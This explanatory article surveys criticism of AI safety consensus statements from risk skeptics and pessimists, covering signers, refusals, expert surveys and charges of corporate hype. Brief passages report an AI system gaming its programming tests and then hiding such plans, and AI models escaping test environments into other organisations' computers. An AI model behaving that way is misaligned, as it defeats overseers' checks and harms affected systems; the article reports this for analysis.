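# Criticism of AI safety consensus statements from risk skeptics and from pessimists

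## The statements and the people who criticise them

A consensus statement on AI safety is a short text or list of priorities, signed or co-written by many experts and presented as widely shared expert opinion about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Since March 2023, researchers, company executives and campaign groups have published half a dozen prominent ones. Two groups reject or qualify them. Risk skeptics think the chance of AI causing a catastrophe on the scale of extinction is negligible, or too speculative to set priorities by, so they tend to find the statements alarmist. Pessimists think catastrophe is likely under present methods and that safety work alongside continued development will not prevent it, so they tend to find the statements too weak. A good answer to one group's criticism often doesn't address the other's.

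Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future, so it includes a world in which people survive but machines permanently hold all the power. Frontier development is research and training aimed at AI systems more capable than any that exist. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, defines superintelligence in its *Statement on Superintelligence* as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar with "most cognitive tasks". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and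 colleagues, 2025) points out that scientists still largely do not know what goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so in practice alignment research concentrates on behaviour.

### Three kinds of statement

Some of these texts state a belief, some list research priorities, and some demand a policy. To reject a belief, a critic has to dispute the evidence or values behind it, but a critic of a demand can accept both and still object that the measure is unworkable, too weak, or aimed at the wrong people.

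The plainest statement of belief is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released on 30 May 2023. Signers of the *Statement on AI Risk* agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence contains no probability, deadline or instruction. The center kept it short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It also wanted to create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that others know it, and so on. A researcher who privately worries about extinction, but supposes that colleagues would find this eccentric, can learn from the list of names that many of them worry too. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signers at launch. They included the heads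 of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI. Meta's leaders were not among them, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes.

The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities. It came out of a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2025) dates its release to 8 May. A planning committee of eight researchers wrote a draft, more than 100 participants from 11 countries commented on it, and the organisers revised it over several rounds. They restricted it to technical research and left policy out. Song and colleagues sort the research into three areas:

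- Risk assessment covers ways of measuring how likely and how severe a harm is. One method is the "uplift study", in which researchers compare how far people get with a dangerous task, such as planning a biological attack, with and without help from an AI system.
- Development covers ways of building a system that behaves as intended. The difficulty starts with specifying what one wants. In one documented case an AI system found weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work, wrote "let's hack", and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. When its developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them. Researchers in this area look for loopholes of that sort in advance.
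- Control covers what people can do once a system is in use. An example is software that watches an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks over many steps with little human oversight) and lets an operator interrupt it midway.

A second conference, in May 2026, produced a new edition with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The main change is the addition of a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing institutions and infrastructure for failures and misuse that nobody managed to prevent (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). The 2025 edition had treated resilience as a small part of control, and the organisers promoted it because misuse and malfunctions had grown over the year. They also added a companion report on AI agents with ten principles, including giving an agent no more access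 than its task requires and keeping it interruptible. The new edition still excludes policy research, although Bengio and colleagues say that better methods will not be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to use them.

The other four texts make demands. The earliest is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. Its signers called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to work on shared safety protocols strict enough to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signers also wanted new regulators, tracking of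 large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) makes clear that most AI research, and all products already on sale, could continue.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, from the same institute, has no time limit. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025. The signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Even people who signed can disagree about how much this forbids. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Hardin's release that it is not a ban "in the usual sense" and only requires adequate safety measures for a technology whose own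 developers think it might kill everyone.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a much milder request. SiliconANGLE (2026) counted 1,134 signers at its launch on 28 July, all employees of firms that build frontier models. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers expect that AI may soon automate AI research and so speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They say each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Fortune (2026)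 that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of slowing down later.

The letter of 13 October 2026 has a narrower subject, containment, which means keeping a model inside the environment its developer has built for it. In the preceding months, several companies had disclosed that AI models had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Canadian news site BetaKit that he and others drafted the letter after talking to people in AI and computer security (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The signers want an international body to set containment standards and record every failure in a register that eventually becomes public. *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come, scientists warn* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that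 in the short term they want developers to strongly isolate models capable of cyberattacks, including by disconnecting them from the internet. They consider the industry's voluntary commitments insufficient, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (Reuters, 2026). Because the letter starts from incidents that had already happened, it is harder to dismiss as speculation than the extinction statement.

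| Statement | Date | Sponsor | Signers or contributors | Kind | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 22 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Future of Life Institute: 31,810 | Policy | Six-month stop to training systems above GPT-4 |
| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Roose: more than 350 at launch | Belief | Treat extinction risk as a global priority |
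| Singapore Consensus | 8 May 2025; new edition July 2026 | Singapore's conference on AI safety | Song and colleagues: more than 100; Bengio and colleagues: more than 100 | Research priorities | Fund and share research in three areas, later four |
| Statement on Superintelligence | 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Future of Life Institute: 134,015 | Policy | Prohibition until two conditions hold |
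| Pacing the Frontier | 28 July 2026 | Employees of frontier AI companies | *Pacing the Frontier*: 1,386 | Policy | US support for building tools to slow development |
| Scientists' letter | 13 October 2026 | Academics in AI and computer security | Reuters: around 400, from 34 countries | Policy | International body for containment standards and incident reports |

The numbers of signers are not directly comparable. Any member of the public can sign the institute's two petitions, and an earlier count of 71,390 for the *Statement on Superintelligence* included 5,000 names from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, confirmed its signers by email or personal contact.

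### Which of them speak for experts

Of the six statements, only the Singapore Consensus claims to represent experts at large, and only it has "consensus" in its title. The Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says its organisers intended it to "demonstrate substantial consensus". The agreement is narrower than the title suggests. The contributors, who took part as individuals and not for their employers, agree on which research is worth doing but report no consensus on the size of the danger. A risk skeptic and a pessimist could therefore, in principle, both endorse the whole research list. Song and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the evidence that Bengio chairs, which says that expert opinion on losing control of AI within several years "varies greatly", with some experts finding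 it implausible and others finding it likely.

The remaining five are campaigns or petitions. The Center for AI Safety refers to a "growing number" of concerned experts, which could be true even if they are a small minority. The organisers sometimes make much stronger claims than their texts do. In Hardin's release, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, says that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence and that "experts want to ban it". The 95% appears to be everyone except the 5% in the institute's poll who supported the status quo of unregulated development, and no comparable survey accompanies the claim about experts. Given such claims, it is not surprising that critics treat all six texts as one genre. The signers and writers also overlap heavily. Bengio signed or co-wrote five of the six, and every signer of the other one, *Pacing the Frontier*, works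 at a frontier company. The six statements are therefore much weaker evidence of what experts think than six independent statements would be.

### Four critical positions

None of the six texts sets out a complete argument. Most of the criticism nevertheless makes sense as an attack on one step of a line of reasoning that the statements jointly suggest, and which runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: AI systems far more capable than present ones will arrive soon, and their effects on the world will follow quickly.

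Premise 2: People may lose control of such systems, or fail to prevent their misuse, with results as bad as extinction.

Premise 3: This possibility deserves attention and money now, on a level with other urgent problems.

Premise 4: The measures in the statements would reduce the danger substantially.

People who expect AI to stay controllable reject premise 2. They see an AI system as a piece of engineering whose faults engineers can find and fix. The most prominent of them is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. LeCun did not sign the October 2026 letter and, Reuters reports, regards the recent break-ins mainly as engineering failures rather than a sign of existential risk. The signers also asked for better engineering, so the two sides disagree less about the remedy than about whether the failures point to greater danger ahead.

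People who expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity and other earlier technologies did, dispute the second half of premise 1. They can concede that capabilities are improving fast, but they argue that a hospital or a court takes years to change how it works, whatever a model can do in a laboratory, and that this delay leaves time for ordinary law and regulation. Like the people who trust in control, they are usually risk skeptics.

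Present-harm critics object to premise 3, arguing that talk of future catastrophe displaces attention from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and exploited labour. Someone can hold this view while being unsure about the first two premises. The two sets of concerns sometimes overlap in the statements themselves. The first footnote of the pause letter cites a 2021 article on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus includes research on sexual abuse images and on chatbots that encourage vulnerable users in harmful beliefs.

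Critics in more than one of these camps also complain that the statements are publicity for AI companies and that they are too vague to carry out.

Pessimists accept the first three premises, generally in a stronger form than the signers do, and reject the fourth. Most of them want a halt to frontier development, whether by one company or worldwide, for a fixed time or until conditions are met. They consider six months too short, and they don't accept tools for slowing down later as a substitute for slowing down now. Pessimists can still take part in consensus statements, since they can think the research is worth doing and still expect it to come too late unless development stops. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, probably the best-known pessimist organisation, contributed to the 2025 Singapore Consensus.

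## Who declined to sign, and what signatures show about expert opinion

A name can be missing from a consensus statement for different reasons. Some people read the text and refused to sign. Others attacked it in public, though nothing shows that anyone had asked them to sign, and many are simply absent. Some people who signed had reservations, and they may disagree with the text more than some of those who refused. Only employees of frontier companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, so a pessimist at a nonprofit could not sign it even if they agreed with it.

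### Refusals with stated reasons

The clearest refusals to sign involved the March 2023 pause letter, and several came from people who were themselves worried about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in Time that he was glad people were signing but would not sign it himself, because a six-month pause was far too short. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, recorded this and many other reactions soon after the letter came out.

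Zvi also declined to sign. He thought the letter mixed up worries about propaganda and lost jobs with the worry that machines would take control, though the two call for quite different measures. He also thought it put so heavy a burden of proof on developers that it came close to an undeclared ban. He was still happy that the letter existed, because even a useless first pause might teach companies to cooperate before they had to.

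Zvi later took that back. In October 2025 he wrote, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, that the pause letter had weakened the extinction statement that followed it, and that opponents had used the letter ever since to mock anyone who mentions catastrophic risk, as if all such people had wanted a pause in 2023. This is one observer's impression and would be hard to test. The claim that the letter weakened the extinction statement looks doubtful as far as signatures go. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an online guide, the pause letter got almost no support from leaders of AI companies, yet Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the extinction statement two months later. The claim about mockery is more plausible, but it concerns how people argue, not how many agree.

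Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, declined to sign for a reason that fits neither camp. She believed that language models would not lead to human-level AI and were distracting people from work that might lead to it. On that view, stopping the training of language models could even make the danger arrive sooner.

After somebody put Yann LeCun's name on the pause letter, he wrote on Twitter that he had not signed it and disagreed with its premise. Other signatures were also in doubt, and Zvi noted at the time that concerns about fake signatures held up the processing of new ones. LeCun does not object to joint statements in general. He had agreed to the Asilomar Principles, a 2017 list of guidelines for AI research. One of the principles is to plan against catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, which a risk skeptic can accept while believing that this impact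 is tiny.

### Public opposition

Other critics argued against the pause letter without, as far as the record shows, ever having been asked to sign it. Zvi's survey of reactions includes these:

- Tyler Cowen, an economist, expected regulation to go wrong as it usually does and warned about losing ground to China.
- Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, thought that the laboratories would never agree to a pause without government and that it would be bad for governments to impose one.
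- Robin Hanson, another economist, saw little risk, and added that only an indefinite pause could ensure safety anyway.
- Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected that the letter dwelt on speculative versions of problems that were already hurting people. The researchers whose article on language models the letter cites disavowed it on similar grounds.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on safety at OpenAI, thought that calling for a pause so early was crying wolf and would weaken later alarms.

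Counting these people as one group makes little sense, because Narayanan wanted less talk of future catastrophe, while Aschenbrenner wanted to keep such talk credible for when it would be needed.

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, was the best-known opponent of the *Statement on Superintelligence*. He called it counterproductive, mainly because he thought that any organisation able to enforce its prohibition worldwide would hold dangerous, almost unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed this view. Ball added that he would have kept quiet if the text had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the condition that development must wait until scientists agree that it is safe, because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, replied that the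 drafters had probably meant the condition as a concession to people like Ball.

Nine months later Ball, by then head of strategic futures at OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi quotes him as saying that he did not know whether AI development would ever need slowing, but thought it negligent to have no plan for doing so. Ball need not have changed his mind to sign, because the first statement calls for a prohibition and the second asks for tools that governments might never use. Opposition to a statement is therefore rather weak evidence of what somebody thinks about the danger.

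*Pacing the Frontier* also had critics, whom Zvi describes only as a group. Some saw any groundwork for an international agreement as a step towards tyranny. Others attributed the letter to the signers' financial interests or to delusion.

### Absence

LeCun also did not sign the scientists' letter of October 2026, but *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* does not mention that anyone asked him to. His opinion of the recent break-ins suggests he would have declined, but this is a guess, so his absence belongs in a different category from his disavowal of the pause letter.

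The heads of the frontier companies are harder to classify. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute has said that he offered the *Statement on Superintelligence* to the head of every American frontier company and that none of them signed. They had the chance to sign, but without a stated reason, others can only guess why they refused. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis may have become less worried since they signed the extinction statement, or they may have been just as worried but unwilling to endorse a prohibition on something their companies were trying to build. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions, because signing each statement meant endorsing such different things. Zvi suggested asking the 2023 signers to reaffirm the extinction statement, which would help show which explanation is right.

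Absence from *Pacing the Frontier* is equally hard to interpret. Neither Altman nor Hassabis is among the 20 names that head its list, but it would probably be wrong to infer that either man opposes the letter. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed, counts Hassabis among the prominent leaders who have publicly supported the ability to slow down.

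Whole companies can be absent as well. TIME noted in 2023 that no Meta employees had signed the extinction statement, when LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist. He has since left to run his own company, and 62 Meta employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the end of its first day. According to Zvi, the conspicuous absence from that statement was Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Musk himself had signed the pause letter three years earlier.

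### Signing with reservations

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed the pause letter. He thought it did not go far enough and preferred Yudkowsky's far more drastic proposal, but he considered the letter a step in the right direction. Yudkowsky agreed with him about the danger and also thought the letter was too weak, but did not sign. In 2025 Soares also signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, although he would have written it differently, because he wanted to avoid quarrelling over small differences. Zvi signed it for the same reason. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, said when he signed the pause letter that he did not agree with everything in it.

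Soares was not eligible to sign *Pacing the Frontier*, but he reviewed it clause by clause. He was glad it existed and liked its frankness about automated AI research. He complained that its opening statement that a good outcome "is not guaranteed" is a very mild way to describe a dispute between experts who put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2–20% and others who put it above 90%. He would have preferred the signers to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Zvi also preferred this wording, but thought the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures. He thought the drafters deliberately left the danger vague so that people could sign without endorsing a particular account of it.

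This is a sensible way to collect names, but each name then carries less information. Micah Carroll of OpenAI signed because the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. His colleague Vie McCoy also signed, but declared "I'm not in favor of stopping" and looks forward to a future shared with many artificial superintelligences. Another signer, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), he believed the company was "gambling with our lives". Their signatures show only that all three support the letter's one request.

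The 2025 Singapore Consensus brought together people who differ just as much. Its contributors included Malo Bourgon and Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist best known for her work on present harms such as biased algorithms.

### What a count of signatures leaves out

Even if every signer meant exactly the same thing, the number of signatures would not show how widely experts agree. To get a proportion, one has to divide by the number of people who could have signed, and for most statements nobody knows what that number is. *Pacing the Frontier* is the exception that allows at least a rough attempt. On the evening of the launch Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, counted the signers from three companies and compared them with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. Zvi reproduces his figures:

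| Company | Employees on LinkedIn | Signers | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

The list later grew to 1,386 people. At least 62 of them worked at Meta rather than at the three companies, so the share who signed at those companies is at most 1,324 / 26,259, or about 5%.

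That low share depends heavily on the choice of denominator. LinkedIn counts everyone a company employs, including recruiters and salespeople. If a quarter of the 26,259 employees did research (an illustrative figure) and all the signers were researchers, the share would be about 21%. But the launch-day list in *Pacing the Frontier* also includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. The denominator can also be too small. Some of the 199 signers counted under Google DeepMind work in other parts of Google, which employs well over 100,000 people, and 199 is less than 0.2% of that total.

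Knowing how many people could have signed a letter would not explain why most of them didn't. An employee may have thought the letter was wrong or too weak, worried that signing might annoy a manager, or received the email on a busy day. Suppose that 5% of a workforce signs. If half of the people who agree with the letter sign it, then 10% of the workforce agrees. If only one in ten of them signs, 50% agrees, and if one in twenty does, everyone agrees. The number of signatures therefore gives a minimum level of agreement but almost no information about the maximum.

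Willingness to sign probably also varied between companies. Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders signed, which must have made signing easier for their staff and might explain part of the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 1,134 people on the launch-day list, 267 signed anonymously, which suggests that many saw some risk in being named. The total had reached 1,324 when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about the letter a few days after the launch, and 1,386 is 22% more than on the first day. Presumably it grew because more people heard about the letter, not because people changed their minds.

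Signers also choose themselves, which can badly distort a sample even when nobody intends it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, taken before it began. The audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was around 50%. AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The comparison is inexact, because the Harvard question was worded slightly differently and offered ranges instead of a free choice of number, and because AI had advanced a great deal in the two years between. But people who spend an evening hearing about existential risk are plainly more worried than average, and people who seek out a petition about it probably are too.

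### What surveys of researchers found

A survey avoids much of this, because its organisers choose whom to ask and know how many did not reply. The longest-running one in this field is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led since 2016. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, for the 2023 round Grace's team wrote to everyone who had published at one of six leading AI research venues and whose address could be found, about 20,000 people. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. The team paid people to take part, and 2,778 did, a response rate of 15%.

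Each respondent received one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about extinction. In the plainest version, respondents estimated how likely advances in AI were to wipe out humanity or disempower it in a similarly permanent and severe way. Another version covered only the next hundred years. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. The plainest version had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high numbers.

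AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 survey round. More than half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, according to Alexander, and 72% wanted AI safety research to get more priority. The median estimate must therefore have been at least 10%. One version of the question had already produced a median of 10% in 2023, so this result doesn't show that the median has doubled since then.

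These answers fit neither group of critics very well. Most published researchers apparently consider extinction neither negligible nor likely. A 10% chance of extinction is ample reason to sign the May 2023 statement, which only asks that the risk be made a priority, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should stop training models. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That wording covers both a slower pace and a halt, so the majority probably includes people who would not sign the same petition.

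The obvious weakness of the AI Impacts survey is that 85% of the people invited did not answer. The title of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* sums up a common reaction to the 2023 results. The suspicion is understandable, because worried people might be keener to reply and Grace, whose team ran the survey, is not neutral. She was leaning towards signing the pause letter when Zvi collected reactions to it. However, her team has a good answer to the first concern. Among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, the median risk estimate was also 5%, so enthusiasts can't be producing the result.

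It is harder to rule out the opposite bias, in which skeptics see who is asking and delete the email. Grace knows of a few such cases, and a very small informal poll suggested they might be 10% of the people who did not respond. Even that would change little. Ten percent of the missing 85% is 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them would have answered zero, and the other nonrespondents resemble the people who did respond, the true median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which AI Impacts calculates is still 5%. The weak point is the second assumption, which nobody can check. For comparison, AI Impacts mentions a larger survey of AI researchers that got replies from only 4% of the people it approached.

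Some skeptics also doubt that the numbers mean much, since respondents who are not used to probabilities may write 5% for something they consider absurdly unlikely. AI Impacts does not claim that the answers are reliable forecasts. The answers do show that some people who work in AI take the danger seriously, contrary to an old assumption, and this is roughly what the Center for AI Safety said its statement was meant to show. A survey sent to about 20,000 researchers, whatever their views, is better evidence of this than several hundred voluntary signatures.

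Surveys of this kind show that experts disagree, but not why. Severin Field tried to find out in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), where "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field asked 111 AI experts about common objections to AI safety and how familiar they were with its main ideas. They fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Even so, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

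The survey result has two possible explanations. Some skeptics may be unconcerned because they have not read the arguments, as pessimists will likely conclude. Others may find the idea implausible and therefore never learn its vocabulary, much as few astronomers could define the technical terms of astrology. A single survey cannot distinguish these explanations, but a study could teach the concepts to unconcerned experts and see whether they started to worry.

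## The charge that the statements are hype that serves AI companies

Heads of leading AI companies signed the extinction statement, and employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They could gain or lose a lot of money depending on what the public thinks of AI. Many critics conclude that the warnings are a sales pitch or a way to get favourable laws.

The suspicion spread quickly in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and four days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The essay's title makes it easy to confuse with the employees' July statement, but the Chinese critics and several of the American critics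 were responding to the essay, in which Amodei asks for much more.

Alexander, who rejects the charge, points out that people mean different things by it. Some say the companies are hyping their products, and others say the companies want to distract the public from current harms. He says the most popular version is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the regulation that governs them so that it protects them from competitors. Chinese officials and newspapers add that the warnings serve the United States.

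### Advertising

The advertising charge runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: AI companies earn more if investors and customers believe that their products are extraordinarily powerful.

Premise 2: A warning that AI could kill everyone makes the products sound extraordinarily powerful.

Premise 3: The companies give such warnings mainly for this reason.

Conclusion: The warnings are no evidence of danger.

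The first two premises are plausible. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, says technology companies have strong short-term incentives to portray AI as more powerful and dangerous than it is. He says a company whose product will supposedly decide the future of civilisation becomes "strategic infrastructure", and its valuation rises. The timing also fits, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the companies as using Coxon's resignation to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed capital.

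But an incentive to exaggerate doesn't show that anyone exaggerated, so premise 3 needs its own evidence. The best evidence would be internal messages about the sales value of frightening people. Evidence that the companies warn most loudly when talking to buyers would also help. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing in late October gave critics a chance to check this, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, noted that the company's message to investors differed from its other rhetoric. This counts against the advertising charge, because the warnings were supposedly meant to impress investors, but not decisively, since lawyers have a large say in what goes into such a filing.

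A milder version of the charge is that the companies are advertising how careful they are. That may well be true, but it has little bearing on how dangerous AI is. Fraud is still a real risk when a bank warns its customers about it to promote the bank's own security.

### Regulatory capture

Premise 1: Safety rules cost money to follow, and large firms can bear the cost more easily than small ones.

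Premise 2: Politicians are more willing to pass such rules when the public fears a catastrophe.

Premise 3: Large AI companies encourage this fear and offer to write the rules.

Conclusion: The rules will protect those companies from competitors.

This conclusion is about the rules' effects, so it can be true even if everyone who asks for them is sincere. People with different politics share this worry. Chamath Palihapitiya, a technology investor, accused Amodei of wanting to "stop open source" and to concentrate power with Anthropic. In *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (Reason, 2026), Matthew Petti blames fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants the government to regulate AI without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

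Testing the charge requires looking at who would pay for the rules that companies propose. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei wants the government to require every company to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a law would cost Anthropic little and its rivals more. But a company that sincerely thought the audits were necessary would also adopt them first and then ask for a law, so the pattern fits both self-interest and sincere concern.

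Better evidence came in October, when the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, quotes Politico's summary, which says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Merchant calls this a bad joke. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that lawmakers had wanted to see what the company's existing proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable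 and Troubling*, still thought that a company willing to offer this text as a starting point must be fairly content with a compromise he finds unacceptable.

These thresholds would keep almost no competitors out of the market. They would mainly limit what the government could do to companies like Anthropic. That is a good reason to distrust the company's lobbying, but it is nearly the opposite of what Palihapitiya fears. Mowshowitz, a safety advocate, also attacked the bill, which he would hardly have done if he were helping Anthropic get the laws it wants.

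The capture charge doesn't fit the consensus statements well. The extinction statement proposes no rules. The pause letter would have stopped OpenAI, then in the lead, while letting its rivals catch up with GPT-4. No head of an American frontier company signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, though all had the chance. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for tools that governments could use against its signers' own employers. The suspicion isn't absurd, since a slowdown that froze every company in its current position might suit whoever was ahead. But whether a slowdown would do that depends on the details of a scheme that nobody has yet designed.

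### National interest

In his essay Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, which he expected would widen America's lead. He added that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. His Chinese critics argued roughly like this:

The argument's first premise is that someone who sincerely wanted to reduce a global danger would not also try to gain an advantage over other countries.

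Premise 2: Amodei's plan would hold China back and keep America ahead.

Conclusion: The purpose of the plan is American dominance, and safety is the pretext.

Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" on 14 September. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei was contradicting himself by seeking China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei also had a commercial motive, since cheap Chinese models that anyone can download compete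 with Anthropic's.

The first premise is doubtful. A person who fears that China would not slow down might think America can slow down only if it has a large lead. Amodei described that possibility to CBS News as his "toughest dilemma". A better objection is that Amodei's two aims may conflict even if both are sincere. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in Castillo and Chan (2026), *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if America also restricted China's access to computing power.

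The charge would be much stronger if there were evidence that the company and the American government had planned the warnings together. Instead, Donald Trump rejected the slowdown within days and called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. Beijing and the White House each claimed that the same warnings served the other side. Stan notes that the commerce ministry treated a chief executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy.

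The Chinese critics are mostly not risk skeptics. The Global Times editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" also warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, and Liu Shaoshan said people should take long-term risks seriously. Some of the distrust is unofficial. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a viral personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu Shengyu expects AI to match his own programming within about a year and calls the race between companies cruel. But he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI openly and cheaply, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it.

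None of this applies well to the July statement. It does not mention China or chip controls, and it calls for an international effort, although it addresses that call only to the US government.

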